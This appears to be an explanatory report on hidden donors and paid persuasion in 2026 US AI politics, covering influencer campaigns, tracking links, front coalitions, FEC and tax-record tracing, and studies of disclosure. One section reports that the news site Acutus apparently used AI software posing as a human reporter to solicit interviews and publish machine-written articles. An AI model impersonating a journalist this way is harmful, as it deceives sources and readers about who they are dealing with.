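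An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. The suggested topics included jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Even if such a video mentions no bill, viewers who come to believe that the United States is in a dangerous race may be less keen on rules that slow American companies.

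The campaign courted "left-of-center" influencers, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). The influencers' followers might well have discounted the same warning if it had come openly from a group tied to AI investors. The headline overstates the public record, which shows gifts from people connected with OpenAI and Palantir but none from either company.

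The press release also calls the posts "undisclosed influencer ads", which could mean that they had no advertising label at all or that they carried the word "ad" without the payer's name. The missing name hardly matters in a shampoo ad, which shows the brand, but a viewer who sees "ad" on a warning about China learns only that somebody paid.

### What the endorsement rules require

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, publishes Endorsement Guides on how the law applies to paid endorsements. Under the guides, endorsers should clearly disclose any connection with the seller, such as payment, that the audience would not expect and that might affect how much people trust the endorsement. Since 2023 the guides have also included a warning that advertising agencies and other intermediaries can be liable for posts they arrange. The guides are not binding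 rules, so the FTC would still have to prove that a particular post was deceptive.

The FTC's endorsement guides probably do not cover a paid video about China. They define an endorsement as a promotional message for a "product", a term that includes a company or an industry. A lawyer could therefore argue that a paid video praising American AI promotes an industry. That argument would be harder to make about a video that only warns of China's progress, and harder still about one that urges viewers to oppose a bill. The FTC regulates commerce and has generally left political advertising alone, and the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial speech.

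Build American AI might also fall outside the FTC Act, which mainly covers organisations run for profit, though the Supreme Court has let the FTC pursue a nonprofit that brought substantial financial benefits to its profit-making members. A marketing agency or a professional creator could not use nonprofit status as a defence. A creator paid $5,000 to recommend a chatbot has a clear duty to disclose the payment, but there is probably no federal duty to disclose the same payment for a warning about China.

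### Tracing paid posts through their links

Philip Dowdell looked for paid posts by following the links in them, a method that doesn't depend on agencies sending reporters offers. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, he concluded that over 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, in campaigns that went back more than a year. The Midas Project, which Tom's Hardware describes as an AI safety nonprofit, runs Model Republic, so the publication has a side in the dispute.

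These links usually sent readers through an address at mycreator.studio, which included a code for the creator and the campaign, before they reached the article. Many of the final web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the click. Urban Legend is a right-wing influencer marketing company. WIRED identified one of its link domains in 2022, and links from that older domain also passed through mycreator.studio. Under archived terms from 2023, creators earn fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation.

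Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen of the campaigns were about it. This is good evidence that the posts belonged to organised campaigns and fairly good evidence that the creators expected payment, but it does not identify the clients. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Most of the posts did not indicate that they were sponsored. One did describe itself as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, which shows that a short label naming the group was possible. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which announced $100 million but left no visible record of spending it. Schachtel's job alone doesn't prove that the group paid for those posts. If it did, Transformer could easily have missed the spending in June, because payments to people posting on X would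 not appear in FEC records or in Meta's and Google's advertising archives.

Several clients probably paid for the articles. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and a network that got a third of its money from OpenAI's president and his wife seems to have had little reason to pay for that. Others defended the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which seems inconsistent with a campaign about the Chinese threat.

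Some of the articles were probably paid for as well. The site Trending Politics filed four of its five promoted pieces under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements", ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales. Urban Legend created its first link to that piece within two and a half hours of publication. A reader might have gone from a paid post to a paid article without either being labelled.

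The Midas Project had suspected something similar in January. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, pointed to similarities in posts by over a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Partisans often copy each other without being paid, so similar wording is much weaker evidence of payment than a tracking code.

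### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an email from "Michael Chen", who, unlike the influencers, may not have been a real person. Chen said he was a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and asked for a comment on a Tennessee AI bill. He already had a headline, framed the story in loaded terms and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director.

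Chen was almost certainly software, according to Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. Acutus had published 94 articles since late December 2025 without a byline or a named editor. An AI detector classed 69 per cent as entirely machine-written and another 28 per cent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston also examined the code the site sent to visitors' browsers. It contained a form with a field for background information "for the AI to use", a button to generate a draft and several references to an "AI interviewer".

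The site also exposed its editing records. On a typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first and last corrections to problems the automated reviewer had flagged, and someone pressed "publish" 10 seconds later. The site published 42 of the 94 articles even though the reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

People dealt with Acutus as if it were a newsroom. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, wrote that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. An Acutus article criticised John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety. It named the clients of his video production firm and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether they intended to keep working with him, a question that could lose him business whether a person or software sent it.

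Hardly anyone read the site, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) judged it a dismal failure. But Johnston found files that welcomed AI companies' web crawlers and described the site to them as independent journalism, so its operators may have hoped that chatbots would repeat its articles.

Johnston connected Acutus to Leading the Future through Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs. Hynes had written or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site. Acutus quoted him as an outside source, and its coverage often suited his firm's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. About 15 per cent of Acutus's articles were about AI, and they tended to repeat the super PAC's arguments.

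The evidence linking Acutus to Novus is fairly convincing, but Johnston's headline also said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site, which was a guess when he published it. Public relations firms have many clients, and most Acutus articles were about subjects other than AI, including drug pricing, cryptocurrency and Senate races.

Leading the Future replied on X that it had not known about Acutus, that an outside vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor. It did not name the vendor, and no published evidence shows that anyone at the super PAC ordered an article or knew how the vendor was producing its work. Plagiarism Today pointed out that layers of PACs and agencies let those at the top disown such work, and that they may be telling the truth when they do so. Acutus had published nothing new by 3 August.

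FEC reports would have been little help here, for the same reason that they do not show whom Lantern and Summit Ridge paid.

Targeted Victory has also been close to the Digital First Project, a policy group that presents itself more conventionally. Its leader, Nathan Leamer, is also the director of Build American AI, and congressional committees and the White House have quoted him in his Digital First Project role. Transformer's article on the project, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, reported that Targeted Victory had set up a nonprofit, American Resolve, which appeared to be a channel for funding the consultancy itself. This is far milder than inventing a reporter, since Leamer is a real person with a public job, but a legislator reading his work would still want to know about the consultancy.

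### Anonymous accounts

Lorenz and Johnston later linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate, according to Obsolete. One, "Doomers are dumb", used a mocking name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". It also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling of their data centres.

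Figures associated with Leading the Future had blamed inflammatory language of this kind for the attacks on Altman. If Build American AI or a contractor ran "John Doomer", then someone in the network was faking the extremism that its allies were complaining about. That would be worse than leaving a label off an advertisement, which only hides who paid for it, because the account may have given people a false idea of what AI safety advocates believe.

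A link to Build American AI could mean that its staff ran the accounts, that it paid a firm that ran them, or that a vendor acted alone, as Leading the Future says happened with Acutus. Leading the Future's statement about Acutus did not cover the accounts. How much blame Build American AI deserves depends heavily on who wrote the posts and on whose instructions.

Some of Johnston's other findings are weaker. He documented sexualised bot accounts named Melanie that boosted posts by groups in the network, but anyone can direct bots to a post, and spam accounts promote all kinds of things. He also objected that Build American AI had recruited its nearly one million "grassroots" supporters through extensive paid advertising. Campaigns of every kind advertise for supporters, and the people who signed up may have been sincere, but the number is poor evidence of how many would have signed up without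 the advertising.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In California, OpenAI was named in a public filing but not in emails to people whose support it wanted. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored a state bill on children's use of AI, which lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then backed competing ballot measures before merging them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. They announced the merger jointly on 9 January 2026 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

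Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee the day before, and the company pledged $10 million to promote the measure. These details come from a blog post by Mysterium VPN, a software company, summarising an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet. A state filing supports the link between OpenAI and the committee. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety", and California requires a sponsored committee to include its sponsor's name in its own. Ann O'Leary signed the filing for OpenAI under penalty of perjury.

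| Date in 2026 | Event | Was OpenAI named? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Joint announcement of the ballot measure | Yes |
| 22 January | O'Leary signs the state filing | Yes |
| February | Emails invite child safety groups to support the measure | No; they said "sponsored by Common Sense" |
| 17 March | The coalition makes its public debut | Not on its home page or its membership page |
| 17 March | Critics publicise a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure | Yes |

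Common Sense Media did write the measure, but the phrase "sponsored by Common Sense" left out the organisation that was paying. The groups receiving the emails had reason to care about that omission. In the March letter, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and a range of child safety and civil society groups argued that the measure protected OpenAI by limiting families' ability to sue. At least seven families were then suing the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations of teenagers.

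Common Sense Media met opponents of the measure in February, and its backers put it on hold to negotiate with the legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March the coalition asked some of the same groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard described as "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Some again did not realise how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two that had accepted the priorities withdrew when they found out. The leader of one nonprofit told the Standard that the episode left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

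Futurism called the coalition a front group. That is a fair description of its emails and website, but it overlooks how much OpenAI had already said in public. People who remembered the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act might have guessed who was behind a coalition with nearly the same name, and a search of state records would have confirmed it. But few people search those records before answering a friendly email about protecting children, and the sender could have disclosed OpenAI's backing in one sentence.

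Even news coverage that named OpenAI could make it sound like a new supporter of a coalition that its own lawyers had set up. NBC Bay Area reported that the company was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

OpenAI later lobbied on the same subject under its own name. On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom to support SB 1119, a bill on children's safety and companion chatbots, and said the bill built on protections the company had long favoured.

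### Paid promotion on the safety-aligned side

No comparable case is well documented on the safety-aligned side. The closest is Public First Action's unannounced gift to Latino Victory Fund, but that money went into an election and the recipient was due to report it.

Safety-aligned groups pay for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has openly invited creators to apply for money to make content about AI risks. A public funding programme is better than a secret one, but viewers may still not learn who funded a video. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) acknowledged that many well-funded groups were trying to get warnings about AI in front of the public. He was responding to claims that such warnings were a paid influence campaign, and argued that industry insiders and political groups were spreading those claims.

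The lack of documented cases among the industry's opponents is only modest evidence that there are none. The Midas Project has done much of the investigating into unlabelled AI advocacy, and it has less reason to investigate its own side. But industry-aligned groups have plenty of money and a strong incentive to publish any proof against their opponents.

Dowdell's tracking links give a slightly better comparison, because they pick up any Urban Legend campaign regardless of its message. Only three of the AI articles he found were cautionary or pro-safety. Someone may have secretly paid for those posts, but no one has identified a client. The sample is also skewed, since a safety group would hire a right-wing marketing firm mainly to reach conservatives.

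Model Republic has faced a milder version of the same complaint. A reader praised its Acutus investigation but thought the author should say who he was and where his funding came from. The article did carry Johnston's name, while Acutus never named its authors, but the question about funding was reasonable because Model Republic investigates other people's sponsors.

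## How did reporters trace the money, and where did they fail?

No public record lists the donors to a 501(c)(4), so reporters had to work from documents made for other purposes. Campaign finance reports list a nonprofit's payments to super PACs, tax returns list some of the firms it hired, and Google and Meta archive its advertisements. Using these records, reporters measured the money Public First Action received from unnamed donors and traced an industry-aligned policy project to a consulting firm. They have not confirmed the identity of any undisclosed donor to Public First Action, Build American AI or Innovation Council Action.

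### Subtracting the restricted money

In April 2026 Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of Public First Action's money must have come from unnamed donors. New FEC reports showed that the nonprofit had given $5.5 million to its super PACs, with $1 million going to Public First and $4.5 million to the two partisan committees. The nonprofit's only named donor, Anthropic, had barred the use of its $20 million in elections.

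Let *T* be what the nonprofit paid to super PACs, and *A* the part of its named donors' money that it was free to use on elections. The least that unnamed donors can have supplied, *U*, is then

*U* ≥ *T* − *A*.

The result depends entirely on the restriction, which makes *A* zero and *U* at least $5.5 million. Without it, *A* would be $20 million, more than the nonprofit had paid out. The calculation would then show nothing, because every dollar paid out could have been Anthropic's.

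By autumn the payments were much larger. The figures for the nonprofit's own super PACs come from Koltai. The nonprofit's spokesman confirmed to Transformer that it had made the gift to Latino Victory Fund.

| Recipient | Received from Public First Action |
|---|---|
| Public First | $1.0 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million |
| Latino Victory Fund | $2.0 million |
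| Total | $26.3 million |

Anthropic had by then given $40 million but said that neither of its gifts could be used to influence an election. *A* is still zero, and unnamed donors supplied at least $26.3 million. This sum includes only money leaving the nonprofit. It excludes the $4.35 million that Public First later passed to the other two committees, because adding it would count some of the same dollars twice.

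The donor lists in Transformer's tracker enter the same donor under two names, "Public First Action" and "Public First Action Inc". A count that includes only the first finds about $7.5 million of the $24.3 million that went to the network's own super PACs.

On 2 December the tracker's donor figures still ended at 30 September. If the nonprofit also paid the $3 million that a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener received in October, the minimum rises to $29.3 million. Later filings can only raise that minimum, barring refunds. The April figure was out of date almost immediately. Citation Needed lists another $3 million payment on 16 April, the day after the quarterly reports were due. At the start of July, Transformer put the payments to the network's own super PACs at over $11 million. Two weeks later, Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy alone had received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit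 between April and June, which took total payments to the network's super PACs above $15 million.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- **Public First Action kept to the restriction.** Outsiders can't inspect its accounts, and fear of the FEC is a poor reason to trust them. Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* points out that contractor money passing through a 501(c)(4) is hard to catch, and that the FEC fined one contractor only $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC. A better reason is that Anthropic has stated the condition publicly, so a leaked ledger showing otherwise would badly embarrass both parties.
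- **The restriction covered all these payments.** In April Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned only federal elections. That is enough here, since all four recipients were spending on federal races.
- **The nonprofit had no other large income.** It will have earned some bank interest, but Leading the Future earned only about $210,000 in 2025 on a balance of up to $50 million.
- **Unrestricted money is interchangeable.** The calculation treats the unnamed gifts as one pool, so it can't match a donor to a committee, or tell one donor of $26 million from a thousand smaller ones.

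The result is also limited because money is interchangeable, and Anthropic's gift may have freed other money for elections. The subtraction identifies whose money the super PACs could not have received, but not what Public First Action would have spent without its largest donor.

Transformer slightly overstated the case when it described the unnamed donors as people who had declined to reveal themselves. Some probably chose the nonprofit for its privacy. Others may have given to support its general work without knowing that any of the money would reach a super PAC, and nobody had to ask them whether they minded being named. Some may also have given openly to Public First.

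By the same calculation, Build American AI received over $9 million from unnamed sources if it spent the $10 million it planned. This estimate is weaker than the one for Public First Action because it starts from an announced budget rather than recorded payments. The calculation can't be done for Innovation Council Action because there is no total to start from.

### Following a tax return to a consulting firm

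A nonprofit that publishes opinions and buys issue advertising may never appear in FEC records, so reporters are left with its annual tax return, Form 990. The publication Transformer used the form to investigate Nathan Leamer's Digital First Project.

The Digital First Project was not a legal entity. Leamer told Transformer that it was a project within American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) dating from 2022. American Resolve's tax returns are in ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer, a free online database.

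| Year | American Resolve's income | Its spending | Paid to Targeted Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 (75 per cent) |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 (86 per cent) |
| 2024 | Not reported by Transformer | $157,500 | No breakdown in the return |

Zac Moffatt of Leading the Future co-founded the firm Targeted Victory. Stephen DeMaura was a vice president there when he established the nonprofit American Resolve, and Leamer was the firm's vice president of public affairs. Tad Rupp, a partner in the firm, now runs American Resolve. The nonprofit's secretary, Jill Barclay, is a former managing director of Targeted Victory and is now president of Build American AI. American Resolve recorded no payroll spending in 2022.

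The returns show that a consultancy's own people set up a nonprofit and that most of the nonprofit's spending went to the consultancy, but they don't show how much the firm kept. American Resolve described the 2022 payment as "media consulting placement", and a firm that places advertisements passes much of the money on to whoever sells the space. Small advocacy groups often hire outside firms instead of staff, but this case is unusual because the people who chose the firm came from it.

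The public version of the tax return omits donors' names, so it can't show whether Meta paid for the advertisements attacking TikTok that the Digital First Project ran early in 2023. The *Washington Post* had reported in 2022 that Meta hired Targeted Victory for a campaign to turn the public against TikTok. The timing doesn't show that Meta also paid for the advertisements, because someone else who disliked TikTok could have paid for them at the same time.

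The return also listed a $20,000 grant to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group where Leamer sat on the board and DeMaura was an officer. Leamer referred questions to the two organisations. The Alliance said it did not comment on grants, and DeMaura, Rupp and Targeted Victory did not reply. Transformer could not establish why the grant was made.

Company registers are even less useful for tracing money. Campaign Legal Center learned from them that the two vendors in its FEC complaint were formed on the same date, but the registers did not list the vendors' owners. Bloomberg Government covered the complaint in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

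### Advertising libraries

Google and Meta let anyone look up political advertisements by the buyer's name. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates, then used FEC filings to find out who funded the buyers. She needed both sources to show that the same donors were paying for advertisements with opposite messages, because the archive identifies buyers such as American Mission but not their donors, and the filings list payments without showing what voters saw.

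Her method worked equally well on both networks up to the last step. She traced American Mission's advertisements to named donors, but those of Defending Our Values mainly to Public First Action.

Online platforms' advertising libraries omit much political advertising, including television spots, text messages and paid posts by influencers. Tech Oversight Project collects advertisements by technology-funded super PACs and nonprofits in *Elections 2026*, but it acknowledges that it cannot catalogue all their digital ads and asks readers to send in any it has missed. If a search of a platform's library finds no ads from a group, the group probably bought none on that platform, but it may still have advertised elsewhere.

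### Trackers built from FEC data

The FEC's website has most of the information a voter would need, but it is spread across dozens of committee names. Several organisations have built trackers that collect the filings and group the committees. Citation Needed's *Networks* assigns committees to networks based on their filings, transfers between them and press reports, which involves some judgement.

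Trackers are most useful for seeing where money went. Sledge combined FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was, and found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, a share that no single filing would have shown.

They are less reliable on totals. Citation Needed's page on the Public First network lists $12.9 million raised and $23.3 million spent, but the committees were not actually over $10 million short. Committees report advertising spending to the FEC within a day or two but can take months to report donations. The page also seems to mix periods for different committees. It includes gifts to Public First from late June, but its $2.9 million for Jobs and Democracy is too small to include the second quarter. Transformer's tracker handles this better by dating each figure separately.

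The same Citation Needed page lists the $3.15 million from Anthropic's employees under "Anthropic PBC", with their names further down, so a reader who stops at the heading could mistake it for company money.

A total can also be wrong even when several sources report it. In April, Transformer reported that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million, an inflated figure. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, later repeated the figure in an article about AI Money Watch, a tracker by the advocacy group Demand Progress that uses FEC filings. This repetition doesn't confirm the total, because the network's fundraising claim and Campaign Legal Center's double counting happened to produce the same number.

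Campaign Legal Center may have repeated the mistake in September, when it put the AI industry's political giving at over $180 million. If that figure includes $125 million for Leading the Future, the total should be nearer $130 million.

### Questions, leaks and offers of work

Reporters learned some of the most important facts by asking the organizations involved. Transformer had learned of the Latino Victory Fund gift from an unnamed source. When it asked Public First Action about the gift, the group's spokesman confirmed the amount, almost three weeks before the recipient's report was due. Anthropic disclosed its restriction when Transformer asked whether the donation was legal.

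In both cases the reporter had a specific question for the group. General questions were much less productive. Public First Action would not comment on its donors, and Leamer did not provide a list of donors to the Digital First Project, American Resolve or Build American AI. Asking is a good way to confirm a payment a reporter already suspects, or to get an explanation from someone who may have broken a rule, but it has not uncovered unknown donors.

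Insiders can reveal motives and changes of plan that financial records don't show. Brockman explained in a message to OpenAI staff why his second $25 million never arrived, which FEC reports could not have shown. But this kind of evidence can be uncertain without a bank record to support it, as with Leamer's text messages about OpenAI.

When an agency offers a creator paid work, as one did with Taylor Lorenz, the creator can document the offer, the fee and the message. But the agency is usually a contractor several steps away from the donors. It may not know whose money it is spending, and the creator has no reason to ask.

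### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has used subpoenas to try to find out who funds its critics. It sent these legal demands for documents or testimony to small nonprofits that opposed its move towards a for-profit structure, including Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Some of the groups also faced complaints from the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, which summarises reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

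OpenAI suspected that the groups were backed by Meta or by Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer. Its lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said it wanted transparency about who funded them and whether those funders held stakes in its competitors. She accused the groups of dodging the question. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said it wanted powerful technology developed openly and responsibly, and called suggestions to the contrary "false and a distraction". Nathan Calvin thought OpenAI found it hard to believe that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue.

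OpenAI suspected that CANI was connected to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, partly because CANI's chair lived in a property owned by a firm called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the Standard that they had named the firm after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street. The Decoder did not report any payment from Musk or Meta to any of the groups.

O'Leary's question was fair. A company that might profit from hindering OpenAI would be a relevant donor, just as Andreessen Horowitz is relevant to Leading the Future, and denying two particular funders leaves the actual ones undisclosed. Using a subpoena to ask is harder to defend. A subpoena can compel answers that a reporter could never get, but a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to respond, and its donors may worry about giving again. Whatever the nonprofit hands over goes first to a company it criticises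 and may never become public.

OpenAI did not hold itself to the same standard in California, where emails seeking support for its child safety measure left out its name.

### The donors nobody has named

Three groups account for most of the unnamed donors. These donors gave Public First Action at least $26.3 million, and perhaps $60 million or more if the total it announced was right. They probably gave Build American AI over $9 million. Innovation Council Action's donors and income are both unknown.

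Various records could still narrow this down. The dates for tax returns assume that a group uses calendar years and takes the full extension.

| Record | When | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Super PACs' post-election reports | Due 3 December 2026 | Further payments by Public First Action, but not its donors |
| Super PACs' year-end reports | Due 31 January 2027 | The same, to the end of December |
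| The nonprofits' tax returns for 2025 | By mid-November 2026 | The size of large gifts in the groups' first months |
| The nonprofits' tax returns for 2026 | By mid-November 2027 | The size of large gifts in the election year |
| Tax returns of foundations and charities that gave in 2026 | By mid-November 2027 | The giver's name, unless the money came through a donor-advised fund |
| Applications for tax exemption | After IRS approval, if a group applied | Any donor whom the group named |
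| An FEC investigation or a lawsuit | No date | Names, if a court or the FEC compels them and they become public |

The 2025 returns cover only a short period, but Build American AI's should show whether a few large gifts paid for the start of its advertising campaign, which it launched that October. Public First Action's first return may contain little, because the group was founded only in November.

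Individuals and companies are the hardest donors to find, because they don't publish tax returns listing their gifts. Their names would have to come from an insider, a court or the donors themselves.

A shared name may link the nonprofit Innovation Council Action to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Charles Gantt, the officer who filed to dissolve the nonprofit in April and then changed his mind, has the same name as the super PAC's treasurer, and they are probably the same person. But MAGA Inc.'s address is care of a compliance firm, and such firms do the paperwork for many committees, so this suggests a shared bookkeeper rather than a shared donor. MAGA Inc. has to itemise its payments, so anyone can check whether it gave the nonprofit money.

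The group could also have created public records by taking part in elections. Axios reported that it planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back. Election advertisements, or gifts to the super PAC that Transformer expected the group to create, would appear in FEC records, but any donors behind the $100 million might not.

### Who funds the people doing the tracing?

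Leamer responded to Transformer's questions about the Digital First Project by saying that the outlet's editor and staff had taken money from, or worked for, organisations committed to an "ideological crusade" against American leadership in AI. He named Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, takes money from funders tied to AI safety. Transformer printed Leamer's complaint in full and linked to a list of its donors and the Tarbell Center's, so readers can judge the conflict of interest. Leamer did not offer a similar list for his own three organisations.

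His statement did not dispute any figure in the article. Anyone can check American Resolve's payments in its tax returns, regardless of who funded the reporting. Funding is more likely to affect which groups an outlet investigates, how it words a headline and how long it pursues a story. Readers also have to trust an outlet more when it relies on an unnamed source.

Transformer's critical coverage of the safety-aligned side is some evidence against a strong bias in that side's favor. The outlet called Public First Action a "dark money" vehicle, suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger", and revealed the Colorado gift the day after the primary. It could still have a milder bias in which stories it chooses not to cover.

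Some of Public First Action's donors could also fund Transformer, which would create a conflict of interest that readers can't see because the group keeps its donors private. No evidence suggests that any do, but a reader would need the group's donor list as well as the outlet's to check.

Other groups that trace the money, including the Midas Project, also take sides. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies. Demand Progress built AI Money Watch to track only Leading the Future, so a voter who relied on it could look up all of that network's spending on a candidate without coming across Public First Action.

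## Does hiding donors make a political message more persuasive?

Voters who never use a campaign finance tracker learn who paid for an advertisement from the line at its end, which names a committee such as Think Big or Defending Our Values. They can't tell from these names that Think Big's donors are mostly disclosed while Defending Our Values' donors mostly are not. Hiding donors can therefore change how persuasive the advertisement is to these voters only if they would otherwise have heard about the donors from a reporter, an opponent or the advertisement itself.

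Political scientists have studied this question mostly by showing people the same advertisement with different sponsors. In these experiments, an attack is usually more persuasive when it comes from a group with an unfamiliar name. Hiding the donors seems to help mainly by preserving that advantage. The overall effect looks smaller in experiments that resemble a real campaign.

### An unfamiliar name

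Attack ads tend to persuade people more when an unknown group sponsors them than when a candidate does, according to the review of earlier experiments in Lesenyie's *Ads and Editorials* (2024). In one experiment it describes, an invented group, Citizens for a Safer America, was as persuasive as the National Rifle Association, even among people who already liked the NRA.

An invented group can make a message more persuasive because nobody has a reason to dislike the group. *Reading the Fine Print* (Lesenyie, 2020) adds that a well-chosen name can suggest expertise or shared interests that the real sponsor lacks. Pacific Gas & Electric, a California utility, created and wholly funded a group called Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote. Voters might have discounted the same message from their electricity company.

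Unknown groups also help candidates avoid blame. Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov found in an experiment that a candidate's own attack helped him less than an unknown group's because voters held the attack against him. Sides (2012), in *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective*, warned against generalising from the experiment, since it was the first to test televised attacks by unknown independent groups.

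Later work supported the result. In *Attacks without consequence*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which people saw the same negative advertisement with different sponsors. Candidates benefited when a party sponsored the attack, and benefited more when a group did. The most likely reason was that many voters did not connect the candidate with the group's advertisement.

This second advantage does not depend on donor secrecy. Dowling and Wichowsky warned that more disclosure "may not completely offset the group advantage" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*). For example, Alex Bores's opponents could have avoided blame for Think Big's attacks on him, even though anyone can look up Think Big's donors.

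### Telling viewers who the donors are

Disclosure can still remove part of the advantage. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw an attack by an unknown group and were given different amounts of information about the interests behind it. Those who saw donor information were more supportive of the attacked candidate, though the format of the information also seemed to matter.

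*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) used a fictional advertisement to compare an attack by a candidate with one by an unknown group. Some participants learned, from news reports or a disclaimer in the advertisement, that the group had either a few large donors or many small ones. The group's attack was more effective than the candidate's among participants who did not receive this information, and equally effective among those who did.

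Groups with small donors benefited no more from disclosure than groups with large donors did. This is slightly surprising, and it suggests that groups with sympathetic donors have less reason to name them voluntarily than some might hope. If the result holds for AI advocacy, a group funded by thousands of worried parents would become no more persuasive by disclosing its donors than a group funded by two investors would.

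### A group that admits to hiding its donors

Viewers see an unknown group differently from one they know is hiding its donors, but most of the early experiments tested only unknown groups. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) tested both in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*. They paid 2,020 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 cents each to read about an invented state senate race and watch an ad attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson.

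Some viewers saw the usual disclaimer that a group called USA Forward had paid for the attack. Others saw the same disclaimer with a statement that USA Forward "does not disclose the identity of its donors". A third group saw a version that listed four donors who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each. Other viewers saw the attack presented as the opposing candidate's own, or with no disclaimer.

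The attack worked in every version. Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16 per cent of all respondents said they would vote for him. The admission of secrecy did not noticeably protect him. Dowling and colleagues suggest the admission may have been too subtle, although the 2013 experiment found that telling people about a group's secrecy could damage the group's credibility.

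Significantly more people stuck with Erickson when they saw the four donors' names than when they saw an admission that the donors were secret. But the difference between the four names and the ordinary disclaimer was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports naming top donors less strongly than the paper's conclusion implies. The donors were also fictional. Viewers could react to the size of the gifts but had no opinion of "Telanova Technologies", whereas many would already have an opinion of OpenAI or Anthropic.

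The ordinary disclaimer made no significant difference compared with having none. This result applies only loosely to unlabelled sponsorship, such as an influencer being paid to talk about China, because viewers may not recognise that as advertising the way they recognise an attack ad on a politician.

### When secrecy counts against the candidate

People react to hidden donors when someone tells them plainly that the donors are hidden. In *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, Wood (2022) asked 504 people about two candidates in a primary for an open state senate seat. Half of the respondents saw transparency grades from a group of nonpartisan advocates. One candidate got a C because independent groups with anonymous donors supported her. The other got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required.

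The C grade lowered the first candidate's favourability by about 9 points, from 55 to 46, and likely votes by about as much, even though the candidate had done nothing illegal and had not necessarily asked for the support. The A grade raised the second candidate by between 4 and 5 points on each measure.

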